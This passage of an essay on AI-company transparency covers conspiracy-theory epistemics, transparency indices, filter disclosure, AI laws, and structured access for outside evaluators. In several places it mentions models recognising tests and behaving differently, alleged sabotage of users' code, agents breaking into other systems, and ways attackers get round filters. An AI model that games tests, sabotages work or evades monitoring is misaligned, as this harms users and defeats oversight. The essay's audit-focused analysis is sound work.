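Sunstein and Vermeule argued that many people believe conspiracy theories because they have few sources and those sources all agree, a condition they called a "crippled epistemology". Such a person can reason well and still arrive at a false belief. They also noted that conspiracy theories tend to be self-sealing, because believers can treat a denial as further proof. They suggested that governments send agents into extremist groups to raise doubts, sometimes without identifying themselves. Critics pointed out that doing this covertly would confirm the believers' suspicion that governments run secret programmes.

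Their diagnosis also applies well to closed AI models. The best sources on how Claude or ChatGPT works are inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so outsiders have few sources, however carefully they read.

Quassim Cassam is more critical of the theories themselves. In *Conspiracy Theories* (2019), he separates ordinary claims about conspiracies from capitalised Conspiracy Theories, such as the claim that the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks. He describes the latter as speculative, amateurish and contrary to the obvious explanation, and argues that their main function is to spread political propaganda, whatever individual believers intend. In earlier work he also blamed intellectual vices such as gullibility and carelessness. His account explains why evidence can fail to change people's minds about 9/11, but it is less useful for judging a new accusation, because amateurs sometimes make real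 discoveries. Amateurs noticed "gpt-5-chat-safety" in ChatGPT's data, and they were right that OpenAI was rerouting their messages.

M R. X. Dentith argues that each conspiracy theory should be judged on its evidence. Dentith defines a conspiracy theory as any explanation of an event that gives a conspiracy as an important cause. The official account of 9/11, in which members of al-Qaeda plotted in secret, fits this definition. Dismissing all conspiracy theories would mean dismissing that account, and it would let real conspirators deflect accusations by calling them conspiracy theories.

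Accusations take little effort to make, but investigating them takes time. *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) gives a recipe for producing a conspiracy theory about any event. One step is to collect the unanswered questions and small contradictions in the official version. No account is complete, and the more thoroughly people have documented an event, the more of these there are to find. If the official version already includes a conspiracy, the theorist declares that conspiracy a cover for a deeper one.

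Boudry's recipe gives a reason to doubt that companies can end suspicion by publishing more. A 319-page system card contains far more unexplained details than a ten-page one, and when a company admits to one hidden safeguard, people may ask what it is using the admission to hide. Dentith is right that a theory built from such details could be true, but the details are hardly evidence for it, since anybody could assemble them whether or not it was true.

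### Four questions to ask of a suspicion

These arguments suggest a short test that a person can apply without access to a company's records:

1. What result would make the believer give up the theory?
2. Would the same evidence have turned up if the company had done nothing wrong?
3. How many more people have to be lying each time a check finds nothing?
4. Could the company have done this, and has it done anything similar before?

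The list leaves out continuing to believe a theory after a company denies it, because a guilty company and an innocent one would usually both deny the charge. A person who still suspects OpenAI or Anthropic after a denial may therefore be reasoning correctly, like Ben in the earlier example of three listeners. The theory becomes a bad one when people also keep believing it through every test that could have counted against it.

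The suspicion that ChatGPT was switching models holds up well. If it had been false, the model's name in the data would not have changed from message to message. The theory involved nobody outside OpenAI, and the company had already announced some routing. The Rothschild theory holds up poorly because believers would have needed a new explanation for why each of the other names was blocked.

The charge that Anthropic sabotages its customers' code has a mixed result. Anthropic has limited Claude's help with AI research before, and the charge doesn't yet require a large plot. But bad code and apologetic replies also occur without sabotage. The result on the first question depends on the accuser. One might drop the charge if a controlled comparison of Claude's code found no difference. Another might reply that Claude had recognised the test and written normal code for it. That objection is fair,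 since models can sometimes recognise tests, but anyone who raises it should accept a check that Claude could not recognise, such as a comparison of logs from ordinary work.

### Distrust of AI companies

Many people distrusted AI companies before any of the disputes over hidden safeguards. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted between August and October 2024, just before ChatGPT's problem with the name David Mayer, 59% of US adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Because the experts were almost as distrustful, ignorance of the technology can't be the whole explanation. But the answers don't show people's reasons. Someone worried about jobs would have given the same answer as someone who thought OpenAI was hiding something.

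The disputes over ChatGPT and Claude provide only anecdotes about what people believe about hidden changes to models. Schirano's post about sabotage reached a large audience, but some readers must have thought he was wrong, and customers who were happy with Claude's code had little reason to post about it. Nobody can tell from the posts how many users believed the accusation, or whether the hidden limits on Fable 5 had changed their minds. An experiment like Nyhan's could measure part of this by giving people the same system card with or without a notice that the company had left out some details.

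In November 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues asked chatbots from several companies about nine conspiracy theories, including a plot behind the Kennedy assassination, to see what safeguards the companies had built. The safeguards varied considerably by chatbot and by theory. Without access to the companies' code or instructions, the researchers could only make spot checks. They also warn that a chatbot that bluntly refuses to discuss a theory may do nearly as much harm as one that endorses it. They didn't test how users react to such refusals, but an unexplained refusal at least leaves the kind of gap in information that people filled with conspiracy theories about the Rothschilds.

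### What the suspicion costs

Companies and commentators can dismiss a real change as imagination. In July 2023 many users complained that GPT-4 had got worse. Peter Welinder, a vice-president at OpenAI, replied that the company had not made it "dumber", and suggested that people notice more faults when they use a model more. Days later the researchers Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published a comparison of the March and June versions. GPT-4's accuracy on questions about whether certain numbers were prime had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

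The users were right that something had changed, but the test did not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton noticed that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always said yes and the June version nearly always said no, so neither could really tell whether a number was prime. Outsiders could establish this within days because OpenAI still offered both versions and the test questions were public.

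When outsiders can't make such a comparison, a false accusation can last indefinitely. Even if Anthropic were innocent, it could not disprove Astropulse's accusation about his projects without the code and the logs.

Arguments about motive also distract people from faults they could fix. Keeper's engineers could find and repair the rule that discarded members' preferences even if they didn't know why Claude had written it.

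## What do companies withhold, and do their reasons hold up?

People could better judge suspicions about AI companies if they knew how much the companies withhold. A team based mainly at Stanford has tried to measure this since 2023. The latest edition of its work, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data or publishes evidence that its safety measures work. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

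The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney got 14. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the fall in 2025 comes from changes to the index rather than from companies becoming more secretive. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added four companies that scored badly, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some companies did stop publishing information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (the amount of computation used in training) and energy use in 2024, but not in 2025.

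Companies also cooperated less. The share of approached companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to businesses. However, the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

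A company's total score is a poor guide to its openness about safety, because many questions concern data, labour and energy, and because a company earns a point for disclosing a result whether it is good or bad. Five questions cover the safety measures added to a model after its main training. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI each scored four out of five, Google scored two, and Meta, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney scored none. Eight companies listed their measures, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well theirs worked. None published enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

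### What companies publish about filters

In August 2025, Stein-Perlman compared what four companies had published about their safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI outlined how their classifiers worked and gave decent evidence that the safeguards were hard to beat, though he didn't think this made a full case for safety. Google DeepMind also used classifiers, but didn't say in its report that they blocked harmful answers, or how reliably.

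xAI announced that it had "deployed filters" against biological and chemical weapons abuse, without explaining what it meant by filters or how good they were. The word could refer to a classifier that reads every answer or to a list of banned words, and a list is much easier to get around by rephrasing. xAI did give a figure for the model without the filters, which it said answered 0% of harmful requests normally and 1% when someone used a jailbreak. Yet the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. Stein-Perlman found xAI's claims dubious, but he allowed that the company might have built narrow safeguards on purpose and that they might work well within those limits. Nobody could tell, because xAI hadn't said which requests the filters were supposed to stop.

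Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says that xAI shares no information about how it reduces risks. This is compatible with Stein-Perlman's account, because the index scored Grok 3, xAI's main model in May 2025, and Stein-Perlman was writing about Grok 4, which came out in July.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards of 2026 are far more informative about how their filters work, but the published figures are hard to combine. Astra refused 98.2% of requests in OpenAI's test without the production safeguards and 82.9% in SecureBio's test with them. The two tests used different requests, so the difference doesn't show what effect the filter had.

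### Testing before and after

Bowen and colleagues wanted companies to test every model before and after adding safety measures and to disclose, at a minimum, whether the model had crossed a danger threshold set in advance. They also suggested publishing the raw scores.

The two tests would not separate safety training from a filter, because both are missing in the first test and present in the second. For that, a company has to test the trained model with the filter off as well. Suppose it put the same 1,000 harmful requests to all three versions:

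| Version tested | Requests that get harmful help |
|---|---|
| Model before any safety measures | 800 |
| Model after safety training, filter off | 100 |
| Complete system, filter on | 10 |

The model was unable to help with 200 of the requests. Training prevented another 700 harmful answers, and the filter caught 90 of the remaining 100. An attacker would not learn how to word a request from any of these numbers.

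When Bowen and colleagues made their comparison, OpenAI had reported results from both stages for o1. Anthropic had reported only the earlier stage for Claude 3 and 3.5, using "low-refusal" versions it did not clearly define, and Google had reported only the later stage for Gemini 1.5. Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" to people with bad intentions from Llama 3.1, but gave no results. DeepSeek published no safety tests for R1.

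Anthropic and OpenAI now publish results from more than one stage. Anthropic's results include expert ratings of the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 and a comparison of Fable 5.1 with and without a system prompt. The same comparison with the filter on and off would show what the filter contributes without requiring Anthropic to explain how it works.

### The reasons for secrecy

What a company should publish depends partly on who will use it. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask which readers a disclosure is for and what decisions it might inform. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure and is a client of Allison-Hope's.) Somebody choosing a chatbot for a school would want to know how often its filter blocks innocent questions, while a biosecurity official would care more about how often it misses dangerous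 ones, and neither needs the filter's code.

The most plausible reason for companies to withhold safety details is that publishing them could help attackers. A filter works better if attackers don't know which wording triggers it or what classifier score makes it block, so a company has good reason to withhold both, along with any jailbreak that still works. It gains much less by hiding that a filter exists, since attackers find out when it blocks them. Publishing an overall failure rate also tells attackers little, because anyone with an account can estimate it by sending requests.

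Publishing a detailed breakdown of a filter's misses is riskier than publishing the overall rate. If a company announced that its filter missed 1% of dangerous requests in English and 20% in Farsi, attackers would start writing in Farsi. The company could publish the overall rate immediately and the breakdown after fixing the weakness, much as software firms do with security flaws. This wouldn't work for a safeguard that depends on users not noticing it, such as the one Anthropic briefly used in Fable 5, but most filters don't depend on that.

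Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their weights from theft, though one might expect them to keep this secret. They included Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for not answering other questions. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this much does little or no harm to security.

Protecting trade secrets is a good reason for a company to withhold how it chose its training data, trained its model or built a classifier. Companies disclose least about these inputs. On the index's 34 questions about data, computing power and other resources, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored three points or fewer. IBM scored all 34 and disclosed that one of its Granite models had cost about $10 million. Wan and colleagues take the wide range of scores as a sign that secrecy is largely a choice. But IBM's score is weaker evidence for this than it looks,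 because IBM had built a small model for business customers and had less to lose by disclosing than a company competing to have the world's best model.

A rival can't build a filter just by knowing its error rate. Disclosing a bad rate might embarrass the company and drive customers away, but that doesn't make the rate a trade secret.

Companies worry that published tests can be gamed, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass by having seen the answers. That justifies keeping the current questions private, but a company can still publish how it chose them, how many there were, how it graded the answers and some older questions it no longer uses. It can also measure how much its training data overlaps with its tests, though Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this. A company could still train on its own private questions,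 so a private test is more convincing when an outside group, such as SecureBio, writes and keeps it.

User privacy is a strong reason not to publish conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of evidence that only the companies hold: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used to shape a model's behaviour, and internal test results. Privacy is a reason to withhold the conversation logs and parts of the incident reports, but it hardly applies to an internal test in which staff wrote all the requests.

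Companies can also publish totals. Anthropic has released findings from a million consumer conversations without releasing the conversations, although Strauss and colleagues point out that its method left out business customers. It could also report how many requests a filter blocked in a month and how many of those blocks a reviewer judged to be mistakes. Its September 2026 threat intelligence report describes misuse in some detail, including a surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. And a customer can waive its own privacy. If Keeper wanted outsiders to read the logs of Claude's work on its code, Anthropic could hardly cite Keeper's privacy as a reason to refuse.

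Companies mention legal exposure less often, but it may explain a good deal of their secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing a model's risks could invite lawsuits from people harmed by them, and that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data. The legal danger may well be real, but secrecy here protects the company, sometimes at the expense of the people it injured, so the public has little reason to accept the argument. The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason not to look for problems, since test results could be used against them in court.

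Strauss and colleagues think companies will probably need a safe harbour, a legal promise that they won't be liable for sharing certain data with researchers. This makes sense if the protection is narrow. It could stop a plaintiff from using the mere publication of an error rate against a company, while leaving the company liable for actual harm. But broad protection would remove much of the pressure to fix problems found in the data.

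These reasons apply to a lot of material, including live jailbreaks, training methods, current test questions and private conversations. But I don't see a good reason among them to hide that a filter exists, what kinds of request it covers, or how often it fails and blocks people by mistake.

### What the law makes companies publish

Companies no longer decide entirely for themselves what to withhold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied to the largest developers since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and borrows heavily from the California law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act.

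| Rules | What the public gets | What only officials get | What a company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Serious incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
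| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Serious incidents within 72 hours, and similar summaries | Much the same |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where the public needs them to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and model reports | Commercially sensitive details, and details that would weaken safeguards |

Under SB 53, a large developer has to describe how it reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outsiders to check whether its measures work. It also has to list any general restrictions on using the model, which might include a filter. But the law doesn't require the filter's error rates or separate results with the filter on and off, so a company could comply fully and still leave readers unable to tell system A from system B.

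The ban on misleading statements may matter more. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company knew that its bioweapons filter missed a third of dangerous requests and announced that it missed almost none, California could sue. This helps readers, who cannot confirm the numbers in a system card themselves. But it also makes vague statements legally safer than precise ones, since a phrase like "deployed filters" is hard to prove false.

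The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. An earlier draft set it at $10 million. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments also moved risk assessments of models used inside a company from the public documents to the confidential ones. Those assessments cover the kind of risk that surfaced in July 2026, when models working inside OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

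A company that redacts a document must keep the full version for five years and describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. An explanation is better than an unexplained gap, and in Nyhan's experiments a stated reason may have made redactions seem a little less suspicious. But the law doesn't set up routine checks of whether redactions are justified, so readers have to trust the company's explanation too.

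Both states also define catastrophic risk narrowly. It must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Blocked names, GPT-4o's stricter replacement and Keeper's lost preferences fall far below that threshold. Even a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably be reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

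The laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure outsiders usually can't check. In the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation their final training run used. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, contrasts this lack of disclosure with Altman's wish to be "extremely transparent" and Amodei's remark that "the public deserves to know what is going on". She thinks companies could publish the training compute of each model right away. That would be a useful start, because people could then see which models the laws cover. Under California's statute, officials who review its definitions must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

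Some information can reach officials without the company's consent. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and companies may not use contracts to stop them. Officials may share these reports with lawmakers, but they are exempt from public records requests. The public will get annual summaries that name nobody, so people will learn that employees complained but not necessarily which company they worked for.

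Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as a first among the states. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't need a safety framework or an audit until January 2028, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require them.

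Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois requirement a compliance audit, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what it was supposed to do. If a company promised to test its filter every month, the auditor could confirm that it ran the tests even if the filter worked poorly.

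Europe's code gives officials more information than it gives the public. Companies that sign its safety chapter send their full framework and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Officials there may be able to settle a question about a filter when users can't. In the 2025 index, signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The code may not have made them more open, since companies that already published more may have been more willing to sign.

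These rules may not last in their present form. DWT warns that the California and New York laws are likely targets for the Trump administration, which has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

Consumer protection law covers many harms that frontier AI laws leave out. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. None of them is among the three states with frontier AI laws. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to harm themselves or others. They also blame OpenAI for agents that hacked other companies.

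States suing OpenAI accuse it of misleading the public into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report. This is the important charge for the dispute over safety claims. The states also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose risks it knew about, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can show that the models share human values.

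OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said its review of misbehaving models had found nothing close to the July break-in. The company may have a partial defence because, as Fortune notes, all the incidents in the suits could predate August, when OpenAI introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. But the states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

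So far these are accusations, and "adequate" testing is a vague standard. But in a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath, which can produce evidence that no system card contains. The states could ask what OpenAI's tests had found before it made a particular statement. State attorneys general and committees of Congress can also demand documents by subpoena, without waiting for a trial.

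The public may still not see the results. Judges can seal documents that contain trade secrets or private conversations, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence comes out in court. In August, Meta ended a trial over social media addiction by settling for $18 billion and agreeing to add safety measures for children. If OpenAI also settles, its chatbot may become safer for teenagers without the public learning what the company knew.

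## What access would settle the question, and who has it?

A court can order OpenAI to hand over its test results, but only for tests that somebody has already run. To learn whether a closed model's refusals come from training or from a filter, someone has to run the model with the filter off. Outsiders can do that only through structured access, in which the developer gives chosen people controlled access to more than the public gets, without handing over the model.

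Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, used the term more broadly, for any arrangement that lets people use a model but not alter or copy it. He compared it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. In that sense, ChatGPT is a form of structured access, and its filters are part of the structure. Shevlane mainly wanted to keep dangerous abilities away from users, but he also suggested letting academics remotely test a private model's inner workings. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* likewise proposes special logins that would give researchers deeper access than paying customers get.

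Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find the minimum access that researchers need. They reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers, some of whom had dropped projects for lack of access. Many tests of a model's behaviour required only sending it requests and reading its answers. But Bucknall and Trager also wanted companies to say clearly which model is answering, and to offer "model families", which are sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as whether and how the company has fine-tuned them. One such family would be a model with safety training and the same model without it.

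### What each level of access can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods that belong to each. The table matches the levels to companies' safety claims.

| Level | What the tester gets | Safety claims it can test |
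|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Requests and answers | How often the whole product gives harmful help |
| Partial internal access ("grey-box") | Also the probability of each token, some internal numbers, the filter's verdicts, and the option of training the model further | Which requests the filter blocked, and whether the model has a dangerous ability that it normally doesn't show |
| Full internal access ("white-box") | All the weights and calculations, and the filter as a separate program | How easily a thief could undo the safety training, and where the filter fails on its own |
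| Documents, training records and staff ("outside-the-box") | Code, data, internal test results and people who can explain them | What the company trained the model to do, and whether its monitoring would catch misuse |

Only the last level bears directly on Arbus's statement that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work. Tests can show that Claude writes bad code, but finding out whether anyone intended that requires access to records and staff.

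Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a serious audit. Testers cannot try every possible request, so finding no failures proves little. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. For example, to test whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics, a black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery, while a tester with internal access can check whether the model represents the user's politics internally at all. If it doesn't, it has no basis for that kind of flattery.

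Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access. It provides concrete evidence about the actual system, which documents alone cannot, since a company may keep careful training records for a model that still misbehaves. This is compatible with the argument for more access, because both papers treat querying the system and examining its answers as the start of an audit.

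Casper and colleagues also say that a black-box tester cannot study a filter separately from the model. But Charnock and colleagues list switching the filters off as a form of black-box access, because the tester still only sends requests and reads answers. The two groups disagree about what the term "black-box" covers. A tester can tell a trained refusal from a filtered one without seeing the weights, if the company lets the tester question the right versions of the model, including one with the filters off.

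That should make the request easier to grant, though granting it carries some risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests, to prepare a cyberattack. They suggest temporary accounts, logs of everything the evaluator does, and supervised rooms for the most sensitive material. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites, as proof that outsiders can examine dangerous technology on site.

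### More access or more questions?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each of these resources helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to stand in for auditors and gave them tasks whose answers the researchers already knew. Then they varied how much of the audited model's internals each network had access to, how many queries it got and how large it was. Where two combinations do equally well, an auditor could substitute one resource for another.

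One task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. In an experiment with 1,650 classifiers, more queries usually cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was reasonably large. Seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap between the groups is the difference between two averages of the classifier's answers, so the answers already contain the information needed to estimate it.

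The results were different for lie detection, where the networks judged replies from four open-weight language models. The score was the chance that a network would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Networks with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's inner layers scored 0.90 on average. A network with only 100 transcripts and a view of one layer scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and a view of one layer scored 0.98. Seeing more layers barely improved the score.

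In the remaining task, a developer sometimes secretly answered a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 could have worked similarly, by changing the user's prompt before the model read it. Auditing networks that saw only the final yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, which is chance, however many queries they had. Networks that saw everything inside the classifier averaged about 0.69. A paragraph of text reveals more than a yes or no, so an auditor of a chatbot might do better than chance. Still, the result supports the complaint that users could not have detected the limits from the answers.

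None of these tasks involved a filter, but a refusal rate is an average of answers, like the gap between the two groups. A tester who can switch the filter off would therefore probably learn more from sending extra requests than from seeing the weights.

### The same requests, three versions

With the right versions, an outside tester could run the three-version comparison that companies could also publish themselves: before safety training, after it with every filter off, and on the complete product. Take system A, which relies on training alone, and system B, which relies heavily on its filter. Suppose that without safety training, either model would help with 160 of 200 harmful requests. These are the expected numbers of harmful answers:

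| Version tested | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 160 | 160 |
| Trained, filter off | 2 | 80 |
| Complete product | 2 | 2 |

The public can measure only the bottom row. In the middle row, A would almost always give five harmful answers or fewer, and B would usually give between 66 and 94. Even 20 requests would normally be enough to tell them apart, though a tester would want more to estimate either rate well or to cover several kinds of danger.

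The run without safety training helps avoid a different mistake, which is crediting that training when the model lacked the ability to help all along. If that version helped with only three of the 200 requests, A's two failures would be almost no evidence about its training.

The tester should make each request several times, since answers vary, and should include disguised requests as well as blunt ones. Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which version produced them. The tester should keep the system prompt the same throughout, or test any change to it in a separate run, because it can also change the results. If the product routes a message to another model, the tester should count that answer separately, since it isn't evidence of how the model the user selected was trained.

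A tester who can see the filter's verdicts could also run it on the 120 requests that B's own model refused. If the filter misses many of those, the two protections cover different requests, and weakening either one would let more harm through. If it catches nearly all of them, the filter could still block most such requests even if someone found a way past the model's training.

### What the tester has to verify

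All of this depends on the company supplying what it claims to. If it left one filter running during the middle test, B could be mistaken for A. Fable 5.1 and Astra each have more than one filter, so the company would have to turn all of them off. A tester could check the filters' logs, or send requests known to trigger each filter and see whether any are blocked.

The model tested must also be the one the public uses. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change considerably in the last weeks before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI gave outside testers both early versions of GPT-5 and the final candidates.

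Repeating the test after release would help. The tester could also compare the supplied model with the public one on harmless prompts, using Gao and colleagues' statistical test. The statistical test can miss small changes, so the tester would also want to see the company's deployment records and talk to the engineers who keep them. The tester would need to check the version without safety training just as carefully. If it differs from the finished model in other ways, such as being older, the tester could mistake the effects of those differences for effects of safety training.

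The accounts used for testing can skew the results. Sending 200 harmful requests from one account could trigger OpenAI's refusal boundary for higher-risk accounts, so the later requests might face a stricter system than most people use. A company could also exempt a known tester from its checks. The run on the complete product therefore needs new, ordinary accounts or proof of which settings applied.

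The company also shouldn't learn the questions in advance or train on them afterwards. The EU code of practice bars signatories from storing or analysing an evaluator's test runs without permission. The code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but two outside groups that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Less than a week would be long enough to send 200 requests three times each, but it leaves little time to check the filters, repeat odd results or write better disguises.

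### Who has this access?

The Future of Life Institute asked companies in 2025 how deeply outsiders could test their models. The answers come mostly from the companies and describe models they have since replaced.

| Company and model | Deepest access reported for outside testers | Longest continuous access before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Filters off, and a helpful-only or base model | Two to three weeks |
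| xAI, Grok 4 | A helpful-only or base model without filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A helpful-only or base model without filters | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | Three to five weeks |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Snapshots before release | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

Together, OpenAI's testers had all three versions the test requires, since some also used the normal interface with its filters on. The report doesn't say that any one group had all three. xAI and Google did not name their testers, so outsiders can't ask them what they found.

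Permission to publish is a separate obstacle. OpenAI told the institute that work done before release needed its approval, and that it had the final say over what went into its system cards. A tester could run all three versions, find 80 failures in the middle row and still be unable to publish the number.

Government institutes have some of the best access. UK AISI ran its first evaluations in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asked for a helpful-only version, the version due for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further. The first three are what the three-version test needs. However, the list describes what good evaluation requires, and companies may not always provide all of it.

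The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5's dangerous abilities and safeguards. The White House has since set up a voluntary framework that gives the government priority access to frontier models. The White House had not published it by 9 September 2026, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release. Without the text, the public cannot tell whether officials can switch the filters off.

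Private evaluators depend on the access each company offers. SecureBio tests models with their safeguards, in versions as close as possible to the ones companies will release. This suits the bottom row of the table better than the middle one. AVERI, an auditing institute that started in January 2026, has piloted a way to give auditors secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR, another evaluator, has worked inside Anthropic.

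Even a serious incident may not bring much access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

### What the evaluators asked for

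By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations replied on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Arvind Narayanan, who had helped explain the apparent decline of GPT-4. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) presented the letter as a demand for more independent oversight. The letter lists what evaluators should have, without directly complaining that they lack it, and the Hugging Face investigation fell well short of that list.

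The letter's condition on access is that evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as a company's own senior risk staff, and can talk to employees alone. Evaluators with that access could run the three-version test if the company's own staff can. The letter also asks for several evaluation organisations, narrow and time-limited redactions, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering result. Evaluators should not have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on their findings.

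Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions whether the people behind the letter meet its condition on independence. He traces staff moves between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund much of the field. Such ties are a reason to check a result, though they don't show that it is wrong. In his follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he makes a stronger objection, that the forum's own standard for evaluators, AEF-1, cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. An evaluator who publishes B's 80 failures may never be invited back, and retaliation would be hard to prove.

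Somebody other than the company could choose and pay the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to handle accreditation and funding. Evaluators would then not have to fear losing the company's fee, but the company would still control the model unless a law or contract obliged it to give them access. The EU code asks signatories to provide adequate access, including to versions with the fewest safety measures. It allows exceptions, for instance when a company cannot find a suitable evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

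### Legal protection for uninvited testers

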